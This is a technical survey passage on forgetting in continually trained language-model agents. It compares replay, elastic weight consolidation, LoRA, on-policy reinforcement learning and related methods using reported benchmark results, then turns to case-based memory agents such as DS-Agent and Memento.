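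All these benchmarks also test only a small sample of what a model learned in pretraining. An agent could lose its knowledge of a rare language or a country's tax rules without any change in its MMLU score.

### Moving to unfamiliar environments

Training an agent on one task can also make it worse at other agent tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, household tasks in a text game, and a simple grid world called BabyAI.

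The models improved greatly in the environments they trained in. In the shop, for example, the larger model's score rose from 28.6 to 86.5 out of 100. In environments they had not seen, the smaller model gained only 3.3 points on average and the larger one 3.4.

These averages include some large losses. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's score in the shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and the shop does not, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list. This explanation may be incomplete, because the same training raised the smaller model's shop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The smaller model's score fell in the household game instead, from 13.2 to 4.5.

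Training in one environment improved scores in similar ones. Training on search questions raised the larger model's shopping score to 47.1, apparently because both tasks require short, specific searches. Before this training, the agent tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box.

The larger model also trained in one environment until it stopped improving and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. It kept most of what it had learned in the first. When an agent trained in the shop and then in the crafting game, its shop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3 after the second round of training. It scored 82.5 in the game, slightly above the 80.9 of an agent trained only there. Training in all five environments in sequence gave results close to those of training on a mixture of all five, although forgetting was more noticeable in the household game and on search questions.

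This is much less forgetting than Li and colleagues found, and reinforcement learning may be part of the reason. But the two studies measured different things. Xi and colleagues tested whether agents kept skills from recent training, and their main experiments included no tests of general knowledge such as MMLU.

### Erased or suppressed

A low score after training can mean that the model has lost an ability or has stopped using it. An extreme case is Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It was fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model with 32 billion weights, on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics.

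Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* that this training had almost eliminated the model's ability to call tools. They used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can choose the right function, such as one that looks up the weather, and fill in its inputs correctly. On one of the leaderboard's two main groups of tests, Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% and the specialised model scored 4.6%. The specialised model failed to make valid calls even when explicitly instructed to use tools.

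The researchers first tried to restore tool use by blending the weights of the two models in steps of 10%. As the share of Qwen3-32B increased, the blended model began calling tools again but became worse at proofs, and no blend was good at both.

They then tried further training, which required examples of a model using a tool while writing a proof. Neither model could produce these alone. Qwen3-32B could call tools, but fewer than one in 200 of its proofs passed Lean's checks, while the specialised model wrote good proofs but didn't call tools. So they had Qwen3-32B search Mathlib, a library of proved theorems, and gave the results to the specialised model, which wrote the final proof. They kept the 18,000 records in which the proof passed and used a theorem from the search, then selected 100, favouring those with varied searches that contributed more to the proof.

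Fine-tuning on these 100 records raised the specialised model's score on the function-calling tests from 4.6% to 83.8%. The records contained only searches for theorems, but the model could again call functions for weather services, databases and files, even though these calls used a different format. Training on 1,000 records gave 83.5%, and training on all 18,000 gave 80.2%. The model also solved 48 of 186 problems in one set of proofs, up from 40, and used a theorem from its searches in 45 of the 48. On an easier set, its success rate fell from 84.0% to 82.0%.

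The recovery was incomplete. Some of the leaderboard's tests offer only irrelevant functions, and the right response is to call none of them. Qwen3-32B did this in 80% of cases. The specialised model scored 95.8% because it hardly ever called anything. After training on the 100 records, it scored 21.7%. Every record contained a successful search, so the model had relearned how to call a tool but not when not to call one. Training on all 18,000 records raised the score only to 49.2%.

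Chung and colleagues conclude that the mathematical training had suppressed tool use without destroying it. They argue that a model learning the skill from scratch would need more data, would improve steadily as it got more, and would be unlikely to transfer the skill to a new format so easily. The blended models also began to mention tools well before they could call them.

The argument is persuasive, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The model went through the 100 records 128 times, which is a lot of training. Qwen3-32B had also written the tool calls in those records, so the specialised model was learning from its predecessor's behaviour. A stricter test would use the same records to train a comparable model that had never learned to call tools. If that model improved as quickly, the speed of the recovery would be weak evidence that the specialised model had kept any of its earlier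 ability.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) explained suppression by arguing that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from its prompt. On this view, a model fine-tuned almost entirely on proofs may still be able to call a weather service, but it writes a proof when asked for the weather because it misreads the task. A prompt that makes the task clearer, or that looks less like the training data, might bring the ability back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost abilities.

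Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They found that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt how a model applies its knowledge to older tasks, and that drops in performance often reflect this disruption rather than a loss of knowledge.

Palit and colleagues trained a small model on invented biographies until it could recall every fact, such as each person's home town. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose home towns all came from one half of the list of cities. The model's recall of people from cities in the other half collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then slowly declined.

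The explanation lies in the scores that the model gives to every possible answer before choosing one. The researchers split the change in these scores for each old fact into two parts:

zₐ(t) − zₐ(0) = c(t) + vₐ(t)

Here zₐ(t) is the set of scores for old fact a after t steps of fine-tuning. The shared part, c(t), is the average change in scores over all old facts of the same kind, and vₐ(t) is the rest of the change for fact a.

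Early in fine-tuning, the model learns that the new answers all come from one half of the list of cities. It raises the scores of those cities for everybody, including people it had learned about earlier, so they outscore the correct old answers. Subtracting the shared part, c(t), removed this collapse, and the model recalled almost all the old facts. The shared part also shrank by itself once the model had learned the new people individually, but vₐ(t) kept growing and caused the slow, lasting decline. When the new home towns came from the whole list, only the lasting decline occurred.

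OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion weights, behaved similarly. When it learned random facts about invented people, its recall of real facts collapsed and then recovered. When it learned which companies made certain real products, the old facts did not come back during training. Removing the largest component of the change in each weight matrix restored most of them, but also lowered recall of the new facts. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

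Forgetting can therefore include both suppressed and erased abilities, and an ordinary benchmark score does not distinguish between them. The drops that Shemla and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured could be either. Both kinds of ability are unavailable to an agent's user, but the difference matters to its engineers because a small amount of training may restore a suppressed ability if they notice that it is missing.

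### Repeated updates

Most of these experiments train a model once or a few times, but an agent that trains every night would update its weights 365 times a year. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), which covers agents that handle images as well as text, found no studies of reasoning with more than nine rounds of weight updates.

*Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) reports ten rounds with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion weights. Their success rates rose unevenly in household tasks and simulated science experiments, and changed little in question answering with search. These scores come from the tasks the agents were learning, so they measure plasticity but don't show whether the agents became worse at anything else.

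Too many rounds of self-training can also hurt the model's performance on the task it is training for. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) measures how much each round adds to what the model could already produce. This amount tends to fall from round to round. Once it reaches zero, the model is training on material it can already generate, and further rounds eventually lower its accuracy. In the experiments, this measure signaled the decline in accuracy six rounds in advance, so engineers could use it to decide when to stop.

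Models can also lose abilities within a single training run. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learning mathematics lost abilities they had shown partway through training, under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To look for the same effect in agents, the researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights for 500 steps on questions that require searching, and saved and tested a copy every five steps. Giving those 100 copies general knowledge and multilingual tests as well would show whether pretrained knowledge declines steadily, collapses early or comes back.

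## Updating weights with less forgetting

To limit forgetting while an agent keeps learning through its weights, engineers can keep training the model on old material, penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, train only a small set of added weights, or train the model on its own attempts instead of someone else's.

### Replaying old material

Replay adds the loss on old data, which ordinary self-training leaves out:

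L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

L_replay is the loss on examples of earlier work, and λ (lambda) sets how much it counts. In practice, the software keeps a buffer of old examples and mixes some into the training batches. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains why this helps, using an idealised model whose old and new behaviours form two separate clusters. If supervised training includes only new examples, the loss is lowest when the model gives the old behaviour zero probability, even though it could represent both.

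In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on 11 datasets in sequence, from sorting news articles to competition mathematics. A fixed amount of replay raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 62.2% to 76.4% on news and from 54.0% to 70.6% on school mathematics. But it lowered the same model's score on the easiest competition problems from 87.3% to 84.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on news with replay than without it.

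The researchers' own method estimates how well the model retains each example, using the example's loss and the time since it was last replayed. It then replays the least-retained examples most often, at intervals that lengthen over time. The method raised Qwen's score in school mathematics to 74.8% and took about 5% more time than fixed replay.

Most developers don't publish their models' pretraining data, so it usually can't be stored in a buffer alongside an agent's past tasks. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the model generate a substitute. Given only the token that marks the start of a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical trial report, a retelling of Cinderella and some Python code.

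The researchers then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on the generated text. The penalty was the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p is the old model's distribution, q is the new model's, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Suppose the old model gave each of two correct replies half the time. If the new model gives them 60% and 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.02. If it gives them 99% and 1% of the time, the divergence is 1.61, although every reply is still correct.

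With this penalty, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Text from another model's public pretraining data worked equally well. But when the researchers replaced the KL penalty with ordinary next-token training on that text, the model forgot more than it did with no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the model also had to learn the other model's text.

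Replay also can't add capacity to a model that has none left. The researchers pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight. It could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English, whereas a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish and kept its English. Some developers now train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so the small models that many agents use may have little capacity left.

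Replay may even help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that mixing in general text during fine-tuning raised 8-billion-parameter models' success at navigating websites by 4.5%.

### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty for moving weights away from their old values:

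penalty = ½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ,old is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ is its Fisher information. To estimate Fᵢ, engineers run the old model on old tasks, compute how fast the log-probability of its replies changes as weight i changes, square the result and average it. Fᵢ is large if a small change in the weight would greatly alter those replies. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, with a stiffness of Fᵢ.

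Suppose the Fisher values in the earlier two-weight example are 100 and 1, the same as the curvatures of the old loss. Moving the first weight by 0.1 then adds ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the penalty, and moving the second by the same amount adds 0.005. The old loss increases by the same amounts, because the penalty estimates the curvature term. In *TSRL*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive a similar expression, in which forgetting is about half the squared total movement of the weights, weighted by Fisher information.

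The penalty needs only one Fisher value per weight, so for a model with 4 billion weights, engineers must store 4 billion values and a copy of the old weights. This is far less than the full Fisher matrix would require, but it leaves out interactions between weights. Engineers also need examples of the old tasks to estimate the values. Lu and colleagues write that the difficulty of reliably estimating importance across billions of weights is an obstacle to using such penalties on large language models.

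### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large matrices of weights. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. Training B and A instead of W therefore takes much less memory, and engineers can detach BA afterwards.

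BA can change W in only 16 independent directions. This may limit forgetting but doesn't guarantee it, because the old loss could rise steeply in those directions. Biderman and colleagues titled their 2024 paper *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, but when Marek and colleagues trained a general model with 205 million weights on mathematics, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, and engineers usually choose a higher one for LoRA, so the test may understate how much LoRA can learn.

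LoRA alone does not reliably prevent forgetting. Lu and colleagues used it in all their experiments, including those without replay. Shemla and colleagues taught small models to use tools, and the models lost general knowledge even though only their add-on weights changed.

### Training on the model's own attempts

In on-policy training, the replies come from the model itself at its current stage of training, as they normally do in reinforcement learning.

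In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this affects forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, using the same prompts for both methods. For mathematics and science, stronger models wrote the supervised examples, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

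The amount a model forgets depends on settings such as the learning rate, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved between the new task and six tests of older abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than supervised models that were equally good at the new task. Their scores on the older tests hardly changed, while the supervised models' scores fell as they improved at the new task. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp loss of older abilities. On science questions, supervised training led to the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

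The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, averaged over prompts from the new task. Engineers can measure this without any old data.

Much of the evidence comes from an image-recognition network small enough to train hundreds of times. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, it had to name any digit of the same parity, so "0", "2" and "8" were all correct for a picture of a 4. The network first learned this task together with recognising clothes. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the results from both training methods fell along one curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% in the language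 models.

Other candidates did worse. In the image network, the change in the weights had an R² of 0.58 when weighted by Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation, and 0.34 when unweighted.

### The oracle test

If KL divergence determines forgetting, supervised training should cause very little forgetting when its examples keep the divergence as small as possible. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate exactly which label distribution does this. They took the pretrained network's probabilities for the ten digits, set those with the wrong parity to zero and scaled up the rest to sum to one. They drew the training labels from this "oracle" distribution.

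Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives 40% to "4", 20% each to "0" and "8", and 20% to odd digits. The oracle labels would be "4" half the time and "0" and "8" a quarter of the time each. One of the ordinary supervised datasets labelled every even digit "0". Both sets of labels are correct, but the second forces the network to shift most of its probability to "0".

The network trained on oracle labels forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore preserve old knowledge if its examples suit the model. In the same task, supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting.

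Reinforcement learning tends towards such examples automatically. If a model samples answers and keeps only the correct ones, the kept answers follow its own distribution, with the wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. This is the closest distribution to the model's own that contains only correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated updates of this kind lead to the correct model closest to the starting point. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the proof explains the tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

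Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training by learning from failures. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own answers, the researchers trained models on science questions with two methods. One used only the model's own correct answers, and the other used right and wrong answers from outside sources. Models trained with the first method forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO, while the second method behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

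*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* attributes forgetting to tokens that contradict a confident prediction by the model, because learning them takes large changes to the weights. Such tokens appear in examples the model didn't write, but rarely in its own replies. Leaving these tokens out of the supervised loss nearly eliminated forgetting in the paper's tests.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

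Other experiments support the link between drift and forgetting. In *GFT* (2026), supervised training moved a small mathematics model furthest from its starting point and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO kept it closer to that point and largely preserved its abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction following declined negligibly after reinforcement learning.

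Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that models forget less with on-policy training but question whether KL divergence explains it. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. After supervised training on general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points on that task but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's usual KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain why the models forgot less.

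Supervised training on the original model's own correct replies still caused severe forgetting, because those replies became outdated as the model changed. The model forgot little or nothing when it wrote new replies at the start of each pass through the data, which is more efficient than generating them at every step.

Across their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, which gives an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit. This R² isn't directly comparable with those in *RL's Razor*, which come from fitted curves. It also combines tasks with divergences on very different scales, which could hide a strong relationship within each task. For the smallest Llama model, supervised training produced a divergence of 48 on general knowledge and 1,255 on arithmetic, but similar amounts of forgetting.

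Differences of scale can't explain everything, though. The researchers' results for two small models on three tasks allow six comparisons between training on another model's replies and training on the original model's own. In four of the six, the model with the higher KL divergence forgot less. GRPO had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting every time. KL divergence therefore distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning well, but is less reliable for choosing between supervised datasets.

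*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that a different measure of drift has a similar problem. Two models moved almost exactly the same distance, but the one trained on fixed examples retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the one trained by on-policy distillation retained 95%. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own replies and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a teacher model. These were small experiments, but they suggest that the source of the training text affects forgetting in ways that a single distance doesn't capture.

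Supervised training also does better when the teacher resembles the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used Qwen3-32B to write examples for two smaller models. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base, which scored higher on a test of graduate-level science than the models trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, it began to damage old behaviour when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

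### Learning more from some turns than others

Agents often have to learn from recorded trajectories because new attempts are slow or expensive. Li and colleagues' supervised models became better at fixing software but worse at other tasks. The researchers tried several ways to reduce this damage, all using the same recorded trajectories.

A fixed KL penalty pulled the model's predictions towards the original model's throughout the training text. Proximal supervised fine-tuning (PSFT) limited how much each update could raise the probability of a recorded token. Privilege-guided supervised fine-tuning (PG-SFT), the researchers' own method, varied the strength of training between agent turns. The table shows the number of problems each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

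| Model and training | Software faults (of 89) | Science (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | Programming (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 |
| Supervised | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 |
| Supervised + KL penalty | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 |
| PSFT | 53 | 142 | 112 | 63 |
| PG-SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 18 | 131 | 102 | 92 |
| Supervised | 31 | 127 | 48 | 82 |
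| Supervised + KL penalty | 16 | 133 | 83 | 87 |
| PSFT | 12 | 125 | 108 | 88 |
| PG-SFT | 27 | 131 | 110 | 85 |

On Qwen3.5, the fixed penalty reduced the divergence from 0.073 to 0.043, but the model did slightly worse in science and programming than without it. On Qwen3, the penalty restored much of the lost tool use but eliminated the gain in fixing software. These results are compatible with the success of the KL penalty in Marek and colleagues' experiments, because they applied it to text resembling the pretraining data, while Li and colleagues applied it to the new trajectories. A penalty applied to software repairs does little to keep the model's answers about chemistry from changing.

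PG-SFT assumes that some parts of a trajectory teach useful decisions, while others teach only one agent's way of writing. For each turn, the frozen original model scores the recorded tokens twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the agent's action. If the hint makes the tokens much more probable, the turn mostly follows from its action, and the method trains on it strongly. If the tokens remain improbable, they probably reflect incidental habits, and the method trains on them weakly.

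The strength for turn k is

αₖ = Gₖ / Hₖ

Gₖ is the total increase in probability that the hint produces, ignoring any decreases. Hₖ is the largest increase possible. Suppose a turn has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, which rise to 0.8 and 0.7 with the hint. Gₖ is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, Hₖ is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and αₖ is about 0.58. The training target is then a mixture of 58% the recorded token and 42% the original model's prediction. The target probability for the first token is therefore about 0.67, compared with 1 in ordinary supervised training.

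To check whether varying the strength mattered, the researchers also trained Qwen3.5 with a constant strength of 0.35, the average under PG-SFT. This model stayed slightly closer to the original, but it solved only 50 software problems and 140 science questions, compared with 59 and 150 for PG-SFT. However, it solved 72 programming problems, 11 more than PG-SFT, and three more tool-use problems. PG-SFT's clearest advantage is therefore in learning the new task, and the evidence that it causes less forgetting than gentler uniform training is mixed. Both models in the study have about 4 billion weights, and there were few training runs.

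Adjusting the training strength for each token can also hurt performance. When Li and colleagues tried a method that trains less on improbable tokens, Qwen3.5 solved 40 software problems, 14 fewer than before training. The improbable tokens included decisions that the agent needed to learn, as well as matters of style.

### Abilities lost within one run

On-policy training can overwrite abilities even when the set of tasks never changes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) traces this to which tasks contribute to GRPO's updates. Once the model succeeds in every attempt at a task, all the advantages are zero and the task stops contributing to training. Training on other tasks keeps changing the model, which may then lose its ability to do the mastered task. If it no longer succeeds at that task even occasionally, GRPO has no successful attempts from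 which to relearn it.

To isolate this effect, the researchers collected successful attempts from reinforcement learning and used the same attempts for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. Training in the original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. On programming problems, for example, a Llama model with 3 billion weights ended 12.4 points below the best it had achieved on each problem, compared with 4.3 points after shuffling. A real agent can't shuffle in attempts it hasn't made yet, but it can replay earlier successes. When Shen and colleagues added replay to reinforcement learning, the models forgot less and reached similar or better accuracy.

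*Agentic-OPD* measured such losses in agents and then tried to reverse them. The researchers saved 100 copies of their 3-billion-weight search agent. The last copy solved 2,808 validation questions, but 4,553 were each solved by at least three of the copies. Not all of the difference is lost ability, since a question that only three copies solved may be one the model occasionally gets right by luck.

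The method starts with the best copy as the student and keeps all the saved copies as possible teachers. It chooses the teacher that solves the most questions the student misses, giving priority to the questions that have gone unsolved longest. Student and teacher then attempt a set of training problems. The method keeps only the student's failed attempts at problems the teacher solves more often than the student does. On those attempts, it moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. It repeats this with a newly chosen teacher until no saved copy can solve anything the student misses.

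This raised average accuracy on seven sets of search questions from 35.6% to 38.4% for the 3-billion-weight model, from 38.8% to 46.2% for the 7-billion-weight model, and from 47.8% to 50.4% for a newer model with 4 billion weights. The repair also caused some forgetting. On 2,000 validation questions, the 4-billion-weight model regained 60 that it had been missing but lost 45 that it had been answering correctly. The method also recovers only what the saved copies can show on the agent's own tasks, so it would not detect the loss of an unrelated ability, such as the model's Portuguese.

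### Expert examples only after failure

Developers often train on supervised examples first because GRPO provides no learning signal on a task when every attempt fails. However, this supervised training can cause forgetting that the later reinforcement learning doesn't fully undo. In Trigger-based Supervised Reinforcement Learning (TSRL), a method from Fu and colleagues, the agent attempts each task eight times. Training adds a supervised loss on an expert's solution only if all eight attempts fail; otherwise, the agent learns by reinforcement learning alone. The weight of the supervised loss falls steadily to zero, so the agent can eventually depart from the expert's approach.

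The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in a text game and then on an online shop, and also in the opposite order. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training on the second task | Household (old) | Shop (new) | Shop (old) | Household (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it | 74.4 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 24.2 |
| Supervised | 69.3 | 18.3 | 29.4 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | 74.2 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
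| Supervised, then GRPO | 70.3 | 60.2 | 58.7 | 84.3 |
| TSRL with GRPO | 75.5 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 85.2 |

TSRL had the best results in every column, but plain GRPO also preserved the old skill almost perfectly. TSRL's main advantage over plain GRPO is that it learns the new task faster, without the forgetting that a separate supervised stage causes.

A larger experiment tested whether training an agent eroded its earlier knowledge. A model with 32 billion weights was trained to research difficult questions on the web. Its score on the 2024 papers of a mathematics competition fell from 18.4% to 13.3% after reinforcement learning alone, but only to 17.3% after TSRL. Both methods raised its score on the 2025 papers. On-policy training can therefore still weaken some of a model's earlier abilities, though the size of the loss is uncertain because the competition papers contain few questions.

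### What a deployed agent may lack

Replay needs old examples, and elastic weight consolidation needs them to estimate which weights matter. A company may have to delete its customers' conversations, and it probably never had the pretraining data. Generated text can replace some of the missing data, but Marek and colleagues tested it on models with about a billion weights or fewer, and a model can't generate good examples of an ability it has already lost.

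On-policy methods need a reliable reward. Checking a mathematics answer or running software tests provides one, but a customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. GRPO also needs several attempts at the same task, and an agent can't cancel a real customer's order repeatedly to compare approaches. The company would need a realistic simulation, as well as expert solutions if it wanted to use TSRL.

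Computing requirements vary widely. Li and colleagues trained their small models on a single server with two graphics processors. Shenfeld and colleagues generated 64 attempts for every prompt in their reinforcement learning, and Fu and colleagues used 128 processors for their largest model. *Agentic-OPD* also requires storing many copies of the model and testing each one.

Finally, engineers need a way to detect what an update has damaged. KL divergence on the new task takes little compute to measure and can signal damage, but given the conflicting results, a low value doesn't show that an update is safe. An agent that trains every night would also need broad tests of its older abilities every night.

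## Case-based memory: learning from stored episodes

An agent can learn from experience without updating its weights, and so without overwriting pretrained knowledge, by keeping records of past tasks and reading the relevant ones before starting a new task. The benefit depends on whether the agent finds the right records and uses them well.

The idea predates language models. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe it as solving a new problem by remembering a similar earlier situation and reusing what was learned from it. A physician may see a patient with symptoms like those of someone seen two weeks ago, and start from the same diagnosis and treatment. A drilling engineer may recognise a combination of measurements from an earlier blowout and avoid repeating a mistake.

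Aamodt and Plaza divide the process into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. When the food-delivery agent next meets a customer with two open orders, it retrieves a similar past conversation, in which it asked which order the customer meant and then cancelled the right one. It reuses that approach by asking the new customer about their two orders. If the reply shows that the question was unclear, the agent revises the question. Finally, it retains the new conversation as another case.

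Storing an episode is usually easier than working out a general rule from it, and the agent can use the new case immediately. Failures are worth storing too, because the agent can use a record of what went wrong to avoid repeating the mistake.

Retrieval should match cases on features relevant to the problem. Aamodt and Plaza point out that the physician's memory helps if the two patients share important symptoms, but not if they only share a hair colour. Some early systems compared only surface features. Others explained why two cases matched, which required extensive knowledge of the subject in a form the software could use. PROTOS, for example, prompted its user to explain any feature it didn't recognise. Language models already have much of this general knowledge, and related neural networks can compare two descriptions by meaning.

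### DS-Agent

*DS-Agent* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used case-based reasoning in an agent that builds machine-learning models. Training examples for fine-tuning are slow to collect because the agent has to run code to find out whether each attempt works. Instead of fine-tuning, the researchers filled a case bank with winning teams' reports and summaries of high-scoring code from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

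For each new task, the software finds several cases with similar descriptions. The language model ranks them by how useful they seem, plans an experiment based on the best one, and writes and runs the code. It then uses the result to rerank the cases and revise the plan. If a solution improves on earlier ones, the agent adds it to the bank. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering, has no such feedback.

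Guo and colleagues ranked the models that different agents built on 12 tasks, with 1 as the best rank. With GPT-4, the full agent's best results had an average rank of 2.08. Removing the second ranking step worsened the average to 2.58, and removing all cases worsened it to 3.41.

In a second stage, the agent wrote code for 18 other tasks in a single attempt each, adapting one successful solution from the first stage. The table gives the average rank, where lower is better.

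| Language model | No example | Random example | Similar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 12.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.8 | 35.0 | 17.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct | 45.3 | 39.4 | 35.5 |

GPT-4 gained almost nothing from seeing a randomly chosen working solution, so the benefit came from retrieving a relevant one. GPT-3.5 did worse with a random example than with none. It also got rapidly worse when given more than one retrieved case, apparently because the extra solutions interfered with adapting the first.

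These are old models, but researchers are still developing the approach. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) adds a case memory to another data-science agent, using a small language model that can run locally.

### How Memento works

DS-Agent started with human experts' solutions, whereas the agent in *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with an empty case bank and fills it with its own attempts. The agent researches questions on the web, and its language models stay frozen.

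The agent has a planner, GPT-4.1, and an executor, which is o3 or o4-mini depending on the benchmark. When a question arrives, the software copies a few past cases into the planner's prompt. The planner breaks the question into sub-tasks, and the executor works through them with tools that include a search engine, a web crawler and a Python interpreter. The planner then reads the results and either writes a new plan or gives the final answer. Afterward, the software adds the attempt to the case bank.

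Each case (s, a, r) consists of the task s, the plan a, and the reward r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. To save space, the software stores only the last step of each trajectory. It keeps failures as well as successes, so the planner has examples of plans to avoid.

The agent needs to know whether it succeeded. A benchmark supplies the correct answers, but a deployed agent may have no reliable reward, which is also a problem for reinforcement learning on the weights.

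Zhou and colleagues write the agent's behaviour as

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) p_LLM(a | s, c)

M is the case bank, and the sum runs over every case c in it. The retrieval policy μ gives the probability of choosing each case. p_LLM is the probability that the frozen language model writes plan a after reading case c. π is the resulting probability that the agent chooses plan a.

Suppose the delivery agent has two cases, one about an ambiguous cancellation and one about a late meal. The model has a 90% chance of asking which order the customer means after reading the first case, and a 40% chance after reading the second. If μ chooses the first case 80% of the time, the agent asks with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If μ always chooses the first case, the probability rises to 0.90 with the same language model.

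The only learned part of this formula is μ. The agent can also improve when M gains a useful case, even if the rule for choosing cases never changes.

### Choosing cases by similarity

The simpler of Memento's two retrieval policies doesn't involve any training. A frozen text encoder called SimCSE converts each situation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To compare two vectors u and v, the software computes their cosine similarity:

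cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software retrieves the K stored cases whose situations are most similar to the new one.

Retrieving cases by cosine similarity works if similar problems have similar solutions. But two situations can be close in meaning and still need different plans, and the similarity score doesn't measure whether a case helped the last time the planner read it.

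### Learning which cases help

The other policy trains a small neural network to estimate Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s after reading case c. The network has two layers and takes its input from the text encoder. Each time the agent finishes a task, the software records the task, the retrieved case and the reward, and trains the network on such records with this loss:

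L = −r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

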